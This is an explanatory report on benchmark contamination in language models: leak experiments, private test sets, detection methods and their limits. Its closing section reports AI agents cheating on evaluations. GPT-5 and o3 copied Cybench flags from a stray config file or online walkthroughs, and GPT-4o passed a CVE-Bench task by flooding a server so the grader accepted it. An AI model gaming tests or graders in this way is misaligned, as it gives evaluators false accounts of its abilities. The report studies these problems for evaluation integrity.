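Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on near copies of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in stories such as murder mysteries. Accuracy was 66.0% before fine-tuning. It rose to 85.7–87.5% on the items whose near copies the model had seen, and to 86.0–87.9% on the other half. Exact copies had about the same effect. Training on similar texts that were not near copies left accuracy at 65.3–68.6%, so a shared topic was not enough to produce these gains.

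This result undermines a common way of measuring exposure. The formula L = e(q − p) uses p, the accuracy on unseen items, as the model's accuracy without a leak. On MuSR, accuracy on the seen and unseen halves would be almost the same, so an evaluator who compared them would conclude that exposure had not raised the score, even though it had raised it by 20 points.

The fine-tuning data in that experiment consisted entirely of copies, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran another with copies at a rate they considered natural, which they took from MBPP. If 40% of the closest 0.1% of training examples are near copies of an item, that item has about 4 near copies in every 10,000 examples. Their new fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples therefore included four near copies of each of 125 MuSR items, 500 in all. The table compares three models trained on this set with the same models trained on a clean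 set, after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Gain on items with near copies, in points | Gain on the other items, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The gains of 10 to 11 points on the other items are statistically significant for all three models, but the evidence is weaker for Olmo 3. After five passes, both Qwen models already had a significant gain, while Olmo 3's two versions scored about the same on those items. Part of Olmo 3's later gap arose because its clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

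However, "natural" is a generous description of the rate, because Spiesberger and colleagues found no near copies of MuSR items in Olmo 3's data and took the rate from MBPP, a set of beginners' programming exercises. People write such exercises far more often than logically structured murder mysteries. The experiment therefore estimates what would happen if near copies of MuSR were as common as near copies of MBPP. The result may apply better to benchmarks of routine skills than to MuSR itself.

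Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains "shallow generalization", meaning that the model improved on the benchmark but not on related ones. Their evidence that it did not improve on related benchmarks is weak. Their control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of detective stories, and Olmo 3's score on it stayed at about 28%. Guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. Their control for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions, which are a poor match for logic puzzles. The gain on MBPP did carry over to HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, where accuracy rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on near copies of MBPP problems. They acknowledge that the controls are imperfect and advise evaluators to choose a control on which the model scores well above chance.

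### Generated variants and the skill they test

Changing the details of a test item may reveal that a model relies on a familiar pattern. A program can rename the people in a word problem, alter the numbers or add an irrelevant sentence, and produce as many variants as the evaluator needs. GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), is an early example. According to the summary in *Benchmark Contamination*, models that scored highly on newly written word problems often failed after such changes. The models tested were from 2024, so the result shows that the fault can occur, but not how common it is today.

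A variant is only useful if it tests the same skill as the original problem. Suppose a problem asks for the cost of 12 pens at £2 each, and the program changes it to 1,847 pens at £3.79. A model without a calculator may get the multiplication wrong even though it chooses the right calculation. Adding an irrelevant sentence also tests whether the model can ignore distractions, which may not be part of the claimed capability. In either case, a lower score could mean that the model had relied on the original pattern, or only that the variant is harder.

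Changes that look harmless separately can also add up to a different task. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on ZebraLogic puzzles that they had altered by shuffling them, paraphrasing them or replacing their categories. Combining two of these changes left accuracy on the original puzzles almost unchanged, but combining all three lowered it from 36.9% to about 28%. They suggest that the three changes together may have made the puzzles and their worked solutions too different from the originals.

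*Benchmark Contamination* recommends that evaluators choose the changes before scoring, then report results on both the original and the altered items, with intervals. A gap larger than chance would explain is evidence, but not proof, that the model relied on the pattern. *Benchmark Contamination* also recommends publishing the generator so that others can produce fresh items. However, a developer can then train a model on the generator's output, in which case every test item would still be new, but the model would have practised on thousands like it.

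### Why rewording removed the gain in one experiment and not in another

Rewording the test removed the gain from exposure on MATH but not on Singh's tasks with arbitrary keys and values, though the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Singh |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 34 to 344 million parameters | 7 and 31 billion parameters |
| Stage of exposure | Pretraining | Adapter training on a finished model |
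| What leaked | Problems with worked solutions | Which of four values belongs to a key |
| Required answer | A full solution | One of four options |
| New wording, same answer | Almost no correct answers | Gains of 3.2 to 10.3 points |
| Deeper change | New numbers and answers: no correct answers | Renamed tables and fields, same answer: gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points |

The most likely explanation is what leaked, though this is an inference. Singh's rewordings kept the key and its correct value, so the prompt still contained the cue that identified the answer. Half of the training records also presented the key and its possible values without the surrounding task, which would help a model learn the association independently of the wording. In MATH, changing the numbers changes the answer, so a memorised solution is wrong.

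The effect of rewording a MATH problem without changing its numbers is harder to explain this way, because the memorised solution would still have been correct. Model size may be the reason. A model with a few hundred million parameters may reproduce a memorised solution only when given the original wording, while a larger one may also do so when the problem is reworded. Yang and colleagues' model of 13 billion parameters and the models of 7 to 9 billion that Spiesberger and colleagues trained all scored higher after training on material that did not match the test word for word. But both groups also exposed their models to this material late in training, so the effect of model size can't be separated from the effect of training stage.

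Even in Singh's experiment, the form of the task made some difference. Renaming the fields cut Mistral's gain in Python from 7.2 points to 2.8, and renaming the tables and columns cut Gemma's gain in SQLite from 10.7 to 5.6. The other two gains hardly changed. To settle the matter, someone would have to train models of several sizes on the same material at the same stage, then reword it in the same way. For now, an evaluator cannot count on rewording to remove the benefit of exposure from a large model's score.

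### Where learning ends and contamination begins

Near copies of test problems in the training data raise a question of definition as well as measurement. A programmer who has written many list functions is better at writing them, and people don't usually consider that cheating. Researchers disagree about how different a test has to be from the training data.

Sculley and colleagues, most of whom work at Kaggle, argue that what matters for language models is performance on tasks entirely new to the system, so no test item should be too similar to anything in its training data. They don't say what counts as similar or how similar is too similar. Splitting one body of data into training and test sets may not meet this standard, because some examples in the two sets will naturally be alike. For basic skills, the standard may be impossible to meet, because a large enough body of text will contain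 a near copy of almost any reasonable exercise.

Others think developers can legitimately build a capable system by trying to include every common task in its training data, since the system may be useful even if it generalises poorly to other tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss this objection to their own work and reply that developers who do this should say openly that they have dropped the separation between training and test data. They also doubt that even perfect performance on tasks that fall between familiar examples amounts to an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

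Even when no test item has leaked, one model may outrank another only because it had more practice at the kind of question on the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) named this problem. The instruction data that Li and colleagues added late in pretraining may have given their model this kind of advantage.

*Benchmark Contamination* counts prior access as contamination only if it lets a system score well without the ability being tested, so whether a score is contaminated depends on what it is used to claim. This seems the most workable rule. A company that wants a model to write simple Python functions has no reason to object to near copies of MBPP in the training data, and the rise on HumanEval suggests that they taught the model something useful. But the same MBPP score is poor evidence that the model can solve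 programming problems unlike those it has practised.

### FrontierMath and the limits of secrecy

FrontierMath consists of original problems that can take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private, but OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, can see most of them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Under the agreement, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know the terms.

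When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, OpenAI had access to all 290 problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI also had 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, with their solutions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the material, but outsiders cannot check whether it kept to the agreement. Withholding the other 53 solutions in the easier tiers offers only partial protection, because anyone who has a problem can try to solve it.

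If OpenAI's models had benefited from this access, they should have done better on the problems the company held. GPT-5.4 Pro did so in the easier tiers, scoring 52% on those problems and 42% on the ones whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld. In Tier 4 it did worse on the shared problems, scoring 25% on them and 55% on the withheld ones. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did worse on the shared Tier 4 problems, solving 5 of 28, compared with 10 of the 20 withheld ones.

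These results give no sign that access helped in Tier 4, but they don't rule it out. The shared problems may be harder, which could hide a moderate benefit. Models from other developers, who had access to neither set, would be a useful comparison. If those models show the same gap between the two sets, a difference in difficulty would explain it. If OpenAI's models do better on the shared problems relative to the other models, access becomes a more plausible explanation.

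Secrecy also limits who can find mistakes. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI identified faults affecting two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. By May an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version appeared on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

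Publishing the problems would not necessarily have revealed the errors sooner. The LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that the first public example problem made no sense as stated, and apparently nobody had reported the error before. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed, and Epoch AI fixed it. Still, outsiders could examine that problem, which they could not do with the private ones.

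An error in the official answer usually lowers scores, because the grader rejects correct solutions. The correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements. Comparisons between models therefore stayed fairly reliable, while claims about what the models could not do lost much of their support. Relying on a private test means assuming that everyone with access keeps their promises and that a small group of reviewers got the answers right.

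### ARC-AGI and the risk of sending a test

An evaluator who gives nobody a copy of a test still has to show it to the system, which for a commercial model usually means sending the items to the developer's servers. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has separate sets of tasks for this reason. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a public training set for ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark's second version, along with 120 "semi-private" tasks and 120 fully private ones. The organisers send the semi-private tasks to commercial systems and use the private ones for final scoring in competitions.

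ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, acknowledges that the semi-private tasks may leak over time. It asks developers to agree not to retain the data and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also monitors the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. Public tasks are more exposed, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked too. But the gap also has to narrow as a system approaches 100% on both sets. If a system's score rises from 90% to 98% on public tasks and from 70% to 95% on semi-private ones, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 3, and a real improvement could explain the whole change.

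Sculley and colleagues would treat the semi-private set as leaked once anyone has sent it to a model. They accept that this makes results harder to reproduce, since nobody can safely use the same items again, and they prefer a steady supply of new tasks from competitions. Under their rule, nobody has to trust a promise about stored data. But the rule also discards many items that may never have entered any training data, and replacing them is a lot of work when each one takes an expert hours to write.

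### Refreshed tests and equal difficulty

Some benchmarks replace their items regularly. LiveBench, as Singh summarises it, combines recently sourced questions with objective grading and frequent updates, while LiveCodeBench continuously collects programming problems and checks answers by running the code. Both rely on developers reporting training cutoffs truthfully. The search of Olmo 3's data also suggests that a problem can be new to LiveCodeBench and still have near copies in older training data.

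Comparing scores across editions of a refreshed test also requires the editions to be equally hard. Suppose one model scores 70% on a spring edition and a newer model scores 75% on the autumn edition. If the autumn items are easier by 5 points, the models may be equally good. Running both models on the autumn edition avoids this problem if both have training cutoffs before its items appeared, but developers eventually withdraw old models. Test designers can instead repeat some items in both editions to put the scores on a common scale. The repeated items must stay secret between editions, so the comparison again depends on the secrecy that refreshing was meant to make unnecessary.

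New items also have to be difficult enough. *The Benchmark Ceiling* expresses this in a simple model of how well an item distinguishes the leading systems:

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the leading systems, and z, between 0 and 1, is how predictable the item has become through exposure or optimisation against the test. The function φ is largest when difficulty matches capability. Replacing old items brings z close to zero, but an item that every leading system can solve is still almost useless for finding out which is better. As systems improve, evaluators need harder items, which fewer experts can write. The paper assumes that the cost per item rises ever faster with difficulty. That is plausible in mathematics, where few people can write or check a research-level problem.

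*The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends keeping test items secret while they are in use and publishing the procedures for writing, checking and governing them. Under such a policy, FrontierMath's contributors would have known from the start who owned their problems. Epoch AI would also have needed more people to check the answers to catch the errors before anyone relied on the scores.

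## Checking for exposure, and what a clean result shows

Many published scores come from public benchmarks, which nobody can make secret again. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) predicts that most public test sets will end up in the web data that developers use for pretraining. Evaluators can therefore only check afterwards whether a model was trained on the items, and their choice of method depends mainly on what they can access. A developer can search the training data. Some outsiders can obtain the probability a model assigns to each token, while others can see only its answers. Benchmark writers can also plant markers in a benchmark before releasing it.

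### Searching the training data

The simplest check is to look for runs of words (n-grams) that appear in both a test item and the training data. A match that covers a whole question and its answer is direct evidence of exposure, but shorter matches can mislead. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, mention SQuAD, a reading test that uses passages from Wikipedia. Training data that includes Wikipedia shares a lot of text with SQuAD even if it contains none of the questions.

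If the search finds nothing, the evaluator knows only that the searched data contain no copy in the form searched for. Spiesberger and colleagues found that such searches miss most near copies, so a thorough check also needs an embedding search.

Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*. Of the approaches they reviewed, only searching the training data required no assumptions about how models behave. But when they checked ten leading models in October 2024, no developer had disclosed its full training data. Outsiders therefore usually have to infer exposure from the model itself.

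### Improbable words

Pretraining raises the probability a model assigns to the text it trains on, so text it has seen should contain fewer surprises. Min-K%, a method from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), looks only at the most surprising tokens. The hypothesis is that unseen text is more likely to include a few words that the model considers very improbable. The evaluator takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages the logarithms of those probabilities:

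Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum is over the E selected tokens. For a 50-token question with k set to 20, E is 10. If each of those tokens has a probability of 5%, the score is about −3.0, and if each has a probability of 0.1%, it is about −6.9. The evaluator classifies a text as seen if its score is above a chosen threshold.

But some text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to class unseen text as seen if it consists of common words. Conversely, text from the training data can look unseen because it contains rare tokens, according to *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024).

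Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen item from the training data above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), the Min-K% detector averaged between 56 and 62 on original texts of various lengths and between 53 and 58 on paraphrases, presumably in per cent AUC. Such a detector is of little use for deciding whether a model has seen a particular item. If the scores of seen and unseen items follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC of 62%, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen items catches only about 11% of seen ones.

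Even these figures may overstate how well the method works. Fu and colleagues describe tests that used Wikipedia articles about older events as the seen texts and articles about newer events as the unseen ones, so a detector can do well by telling old topics from new ones. When other researchers took seen and unseen text from the same collection, Min-K% and similar methods did little better than guessing. Fu and colleagues got the same result in their own experiments on three common assumptions, and they suggest that models may learn the general character of their training data without memorising individual texts.

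People still use Min-K% to argue that models haven't seen a benchmark. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a Min-K% check to confirm that its datasets were largely absent from pretraining data. The paper states the rule backwards, classing a text as unseen when its score is above the threshold. This may be only an error in the write-up, but even a correct Min-K% check would be weak evidence for that conclusion.

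### The order of the items

Oren and colleagues found a way to control the rate of false alarms. If a benchmark file lists its items in random order, a model that never trained on the file is no more likely to assign a high probability to that order than to any other, but a model that did may have learned which item follows which.

Their null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the test set. They also assume that the items are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely when the writers made the file. To run the test, the evaluator joins the items in their published order and adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities. They then shuffle the items m times and do the same for each shuffle. The p-value is

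p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

If 2 of 99 shuffles are more probable than the published order, p is 3/100, or 0.03. Under the null hypothesis, a p-value that low comes up at most 3% of the time.

With 99 shuffles p can never fall below 0.01, and very small p-values would take billions of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into consecutive blocks, called shards, and shuffle the items within each one. For every shard they calculate

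s = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

A t-test then shows whether the average of s over all shards is reliably above zero.

To find out how many copies of a test set the statistical test could detect, the researchers trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. The statistical test missed the three test sets that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, with p-values of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. In a second experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies. This sensitivity is useful because as few as four copies can raise a score.

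A low p-value is strong evidence that the model trained on the file, provided the published order was random, which it often isn't. Fourteen of the files that make up MMLU produced low p-values on models that could not have seen them. The evaluator also has to allow for the number of tests. Oren and colleagues ran 31 tests on four public models, and chance alone would produce one or two p-values below 0.05. The lowest was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions, and they call that result borderline.

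A high p-value makes it unlikely that the training data contained many verbatim copies of the benchmark in its published order, at least for a model that memorises as readily as the one in the study. It doesn't rule out that the model saw a single copy, reworded items or the items' source documents. It also doesn't rule out fine-tuning on the items in random order, which is how developers normally fine-tune.

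### Markers planted before release

The order of the items in a file is useful evidence because a model can't work it out by skill. A benchmark's writers can deliberately add other information of this kind. The simplest is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters in every file of the benchmark. Developers can use it to filter the files out of training data, and Fu and colleagues list several proposals to test for exposure by measuring the probability a model assigns to the string.

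If a model can reproduce a benchmark's canary string, it trained on some document that contained the string. That document may have been the benchmark or a web page that quoted the string. If the model can't reproduce it, the model may still have trained on the benchmark's files, but too few times to memorise the string, or on copies of the questions that didn't include it.

DyePack, by Cheng and colleagues (2025), puts randomised markers into the benchmark, as Opoku and Banahene (2026) describe in *CleanScore*. As a simplified example, suppose the benchmark's writers add ten nonsense questions with four options each and choose the "right" answers at random. A model that never saw the answer key has a one in four chance of matching each answer, so it will match eight or more about once in 2,400 tries. A model that matches that many almost certainly trained on the key. A lower score doesn't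 rule out exposure, because the model may have trained on a copy with the nonsense questions removed. The method can't detect exposure to a benchmark that is already public without markers.

### Comparing answers on old and new questions

An evaluator who can see only a model's text output can ask it to complete partial test items, as Wu and colleagues did with MATH-500. Long, exact completions that could not have been guessed are convincing evidence of exposure. Failure to complete the items is only weak evidence against exposure because, as Fu and colleagues point out, models usually memorise text word for word only after seeing it repeatedly.

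The evaluator can also write a second test and compare scores. In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of new problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. According to Opoku and Banahene's summary, some model families scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while others showed almost no gap. The models are now old, but the design is still useful because it directly tests whether a score carries over to new problems.

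A model could score lower on the new test because it was exposed to the old items, because it had practice at the old benchmark's style, or because the new test is harder than intended. Equal scores suggest that the old score is a fair guide to performance on new problems of the same kind. They don't rule out exposure, since exposure to near copies of old items can also raise scores on new ones, as it did on MuSR.

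ConStat (Dekoninck and colleagues, 2024) uses reference models to correct for the difference in difficulty between an old benchmark and a new test. For example, if the reference models score 4 points lower on the new test and the model under suspicion scores 12 points lower, difficulty doesn't explain the other 8 points. The correction works only if the reference models did not train on the old benchmark. If they did, it also removes part of the contamination effect, so a null result is less reassuring.

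Rewording existing items takes less work than writing new ones and keeps the problem the same, but it can change the difficulty. Opoku and Banahene cite a 2026 analysis by Xiao and Cheng in which models that had not been exposed to the test items scored about 21 points lower on reworded HellaSwag items than on the originals. An auditor who took that gap as evidence of exposure would have wrongly flagged those models.

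### CleanScore step by step

CleanScore is Opoku and Banahene's attempt to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of rewording. For each test item they prepare two fresh forms that keep the numbers, facts and answer but change the wording. The model answers all three, and each item i gets a difference:

Dᵢ = (1 if the original is right, otherwise 0) − (share of the fresh forms that are right)

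If the model gets the original right and one of the two fresh forms wrong, D is 0.5. The average of D over the sampled items estimates the public-form advantage, Δ, which is how much better the model does on the published wording than on fresh forms.

The estimate needs a margin of error. Since D always lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the estimate from n items is wrong by more than ε to 2·exp(−nε²/2). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives the half-width of a 95% interval:

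h = √(2 ln(2/0.05) / n)

For n = 200, the logarithm is 3.689, so h = √(7.378/200) = 0.192, or about 19 points. An audit of this size that found no difference at all would rule out only an advantage of more than 19 points. By this formula, reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 2,950 items, more than twice as many as GSM8K's test set contains.

The formula gives a wide interval because it holds for any data. In practice, most items have a D of zero, and an ordinary interval based on the observed variation is much narrower, between 2.9 and 5.8 points either way in Opoku and Banahene's audit. They rely on the ordinary interval only if the audit has at least 200 items and at least 30 of them have a nonzero D.

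Δ still mixes two things:

Δ = τ + b

Here τ is the part of the gap due to exposure, and b is the part that rewording alone would cause. To estimate b, they had a language model draft a control bank of questions that had never been public. Each question has a first version in the style of the benchmark and two rewordings. A model can't have seen these questions before, so its average gap on them, b_C, must come from the rewording or from chance.

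The gap on the control bank need not equal the gap on the benchmark, so they allow the two to differ by up to ρ. If the interval for Δ runs from L to U and the interval for b_C from L_C to U_C, then τ lies between

L − U_C − ρ and U − L_C + ρ

If Δ is between 2 and 12 points, b_C is between −3 and 5, and ρ is 2, then τ is between −5 and 17 points. The model did better on the published wording, but rewording alone could explain the difference. Opoku and Banahene claim an advantage consistent with exposure only if the intervals for Δ and τ both exclude zero.

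The choice of ρ is a judgement. The main results use 2 points, which may be too small, because rewording might affect the human-written questions in GSM8K differently from the control questions, which a language model drafted.

### Five models and no finding

Opoku and Banahene audited five open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 200 items from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The ten estimates of Δ ranged from −2.5 to 4.5 points, and every interval included zero. The upper end of the interval was about 5 points or less for four estimates and about 21 points for the least precise one. OLMo 2, whose training data are public, gave results similar to those of models with undisclosed data.

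In the first run, a limit of 320 tokens per answer cut off up to 41% of one model's answers on GSM8K, a fault unrelated to exposure. With the limit raised to 768 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 71% to 93%, but there was still no sign of an advantage on the published wording.

They also calculated how often the audit would have detected a real advantage. With 200 items, the interval for Δ excluded zero in at least 95% of simulated audits with a planted 10-point advantage. The full rule, which also requires the interval for τ to exclude zero, detected the same advantage in only 5% of audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC, because the small control banks, with 60 and 40 questions, made the interval for τ too wide. Even with 800 audited items and 200 control questions, the rule would detect a 10-point advantage on GSM8K only 58% of the time.

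If a model doesn't trigger the rule, that is therefore very weak evidence that it has no advantage. Someone who began with even odds that a model had a 10-point advantage on GSM8K or none should still put the chance of the 10-point advantage at about 49% afterwards. The intervals for Δ are more informative, but they bound only the advantage tied to the published wording.

### The part of a leak that rewording misses

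Opoku and Banahene deliberately leaked test items into training data to find out how much the effect of a leak depends on wording. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 records that included the published wording of 100 GSM8K items, and kept another 100 items out as a control. They trained each model four times, with different random seeds, and measured how much more accuracy changed on the leaked items than on the control items. The table gives the averages in percentage points.

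| Model | Gain on the leaked wording | Gain on paraphrases the model never saw | Gap visible to a paraphrase audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

The leak raised accuracy by about 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 points on unseen paraphrases. An audit that compares the two would detect only the 6-point difference and miss an estimated 76% of the effect (95% interval: 50% to 113%). Values above 100% mean the models gained more on the paraphrases than on the wording they had trained on, as StableLM did.

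An auditor can't correct for this by scaling up the visible gap, because the right multiplier depends on how much of the effect is invisible. The true effect is twice the gap if half is invisible, and about four times the gap if 76% is. If all of it is invisible, the gap contains no information about the size of the effect. Phi-3-mini's interval on GSM8K had an upper end of 5.3 points, which would allow a total effect of about 11 points if half is invisible and 22 if 76% is.

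The experiment used small models and a deliberate, concentrated leak, so the shares may differ for a large model accidentally trained on the items. In one run, OLMo's accuracy on the control items fell by 34 points, so much of its advantage on the leaked items came from avoiding a similar decline there. Still, the experiment shows that rewording the items can fail to remove the benefit of exposure, even in models of about a billion parameters.

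The audit failed more completely on ARC. It had reworded the questions but kept the answer options, so a model that had memorised the text of the right option could still pick it. After a planted leak, StableLM gained 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the reworded ones, so the audit would have missed the leak. When Opoku and Banahene reworded the options too, an average of about 20 points of the gain remained across four training runs.

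A leak can lower a score if its format does not match how the test is scored. In an earlier attempt with ARC, training on leaked items lowered accuracy on them by 18 points. The training records gave only the letter of the right answer, while the scoring program compared the probabilities of the options' full text. The model learned to favour whichever option came first.

### Reasoning models

Detectors do even worse on models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. Wang and colleagues tried ten detectors on models they had fine-tuned on half the items from six benchmarks. Some worked at first. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a detector that measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own answers had an AUC of 75%, and LiRA, which compares the model with a reference model, reached 89%.

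After a short round of reinforcement learning on clean questions, these figures fell to 61% and 80%, but more than half of the gain in scores remained. After a longer round of 156 steps, detectors that rely only on the model's token probabilities performed close to chance. Further training can therefore weaken the evidence of a leak while the score stays inflated.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to clipping, which limits how far one answer can change the model in a single update during reinforcement learning. Their analysis suggests that clipping lets the model's confidence on unseen items catch up with its confidence on seen ones. In an experiment that supports this, the same training without clipping lowered the first detector's AUC by only about 2 points. More fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the leak either. Because many training methods routinely use clipping, a developer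 could erase the evidence without meaning to.

Detection was no easier when fine-tuning on the test items was the final training step. Across four reasoning models, LiRA's average AUC was between 52% and 66%. The models had become more confident both on the items they had trained on and on similar items they had never seen. The detectors also had to use the models' own answers, because an outside auditor would not have the worked solutions used in training.

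Exposure through reinforcement learning itself leaves a different trace. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* that this training rewards right answers without raising the probability of any fixed text. On two 7-billion-parameter models, Min-K% and two similar detectors had average AUCs between 42% and 53%, where 50% is chance.

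Their own method, Self-Critique, relies on the tendency of reinforcement learning to settle a model on one way of solving a problem. The evaluator first records the model's most probable answer and its entropy at each token, a measure of how undecided the model was:

H_t = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v that could come next. The evaluator then shows the model its answer, asks for a different solution and records the entropies again. If the two sequences of entropies are very similar, the model probably reused a solution path it had learned, and the method classifies the problem as seen.

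Self-Critique had average AUCs of 70% and 64% on the two models, which is better than guessing but too low to show whether a model saw a particular problem. Some of the tests were also small, such as each year's AIME, which has only 30 problems. Half of those were seen, so each AIME AUC has a standard error of about 9 points. The method needs token probabilities, though those of the three most probable tokens at each step were almost enough.

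### What "none detected" means

Success at detecting exposure doesn't imply success at estimating its effect, or the reverse. Self-Critique, for example, may flag exposure from a short round of reinforcement learning, even though such a round did not significantly raise scores in Wang and colleagues' experiments. In Opoku and Banahene's audit, Phi-3-mini assigned higher probabilities to its chosen answers on ARC's published wording than on the fresh wording, but its accuracy was the same on both. A detector based on confidence therefore flagged the model, while an audit based on accuracy did not. The confidence result is not significant after correction for ten tests.

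The reverse happened with the planted leak in StableLM, which raised accuracy on the leaked items but produced no positive gap for a paraphrase audit to detect.

A result of "none detected" therefore covers only what the method could find with the access available. A developer who searches all the training data for exact copies and finds none can rule out exact copies, but not near copies. An outsider who gets a null result from the order test can say that the model showed no detectable preference for the published order. A null result from a paraphrase audit puts an upper bound on how much the model could depend on the published wording. A fresh test of equal difficulty is more useful than any of these checks for learning how well the model would do on new problems, because it measures that performance directly. But the score on a fresh test doesn't show whether the model worked out its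 answers or looked them up, so an evaluator also has to check the transcripts.

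## Answers the model finds during the test

A model that never trained on a test item can still find the answer during the test if its harness gives it access to a source that contains it. Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. An agent may be able to search the web, run commands or open files on the computer that hosts the test, and it can copy any answer it finds.

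*Benchmark Contamination* counts looking up answers during the test as the fifth route by which answers reach a model and calls it acquired contamination. The other four depend on the training data, so they affect every run of a given model on a given test, but lookup can vary between runs. A model may have a network connection in one run and not in another, and even with a connection it may search for the answer in only some attempts. A benchmark's writers therefore can't promise that scores on it are free of lookup. Only the evaluator who ran the test can establish that, by checking what the model could access and what it did.

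The risk probably grows as agents improve, because finding a stray file or an old forum post takes some competence. Most known cases involve the more capable agents, but *Benchmark Contamination* warns that this is partly because only tests of agents produce transcripts that would show a lookup.

### Stray files, web pages and weak graders

Some answers are already in the test environment, where a model can find them without internet access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, tests models on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges in which the model must find a secret string called a flag. CAISI discovered that someone had accidentally left a solution string in a task's configuration file and that agents had found it.

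Other answers are online. The Cybench challenges come from past competitions, and competitors or organisers have posted walkthroughs for many of them. Tests built from old software bugs have the same weakness, because each project's public code now contains the fix.

Grader gaming also earns undeserved credit, but the model doesn't learn the answer. *Benchmark Contamination* separates it from finding the answer during the test by whether the model's action changed the information it had about the answer or how the scoring program treated an answer already fixed. CAISI found an example on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities. GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. Instead it overwhelmed the server with random data, and the grader gave it credit because the server had gone down. A stricter grader could have caught that, but no grader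 that checks only the final string can catch a flag copied from a walkthrough, because the flag is correct.

CAISI calls both kinds of behaviour cheating, whether or not the model broke a stated rule. CAISI's *Background* argues that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the solution went against the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's intent.

### CAISI's search of its own transcripts

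*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman (late 2025), reported what CAISI had found in transcripts of its past tests. There were too many to read by hand, so CAISI had language models review them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the process. Three reviewer models received each transcript with a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer reported any cheating it detected, with a confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept the detections whose average confidence was at least 5. People then checked every reported case in which cheating had led to a success.

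On Cybench's 40 tasks, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 succeeded by finding a flag or walkthrough online, and one such case for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It found none for the other models, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. According to Hamin and Edelman, at least 0.3% of Cybench transcripts contain such a success.

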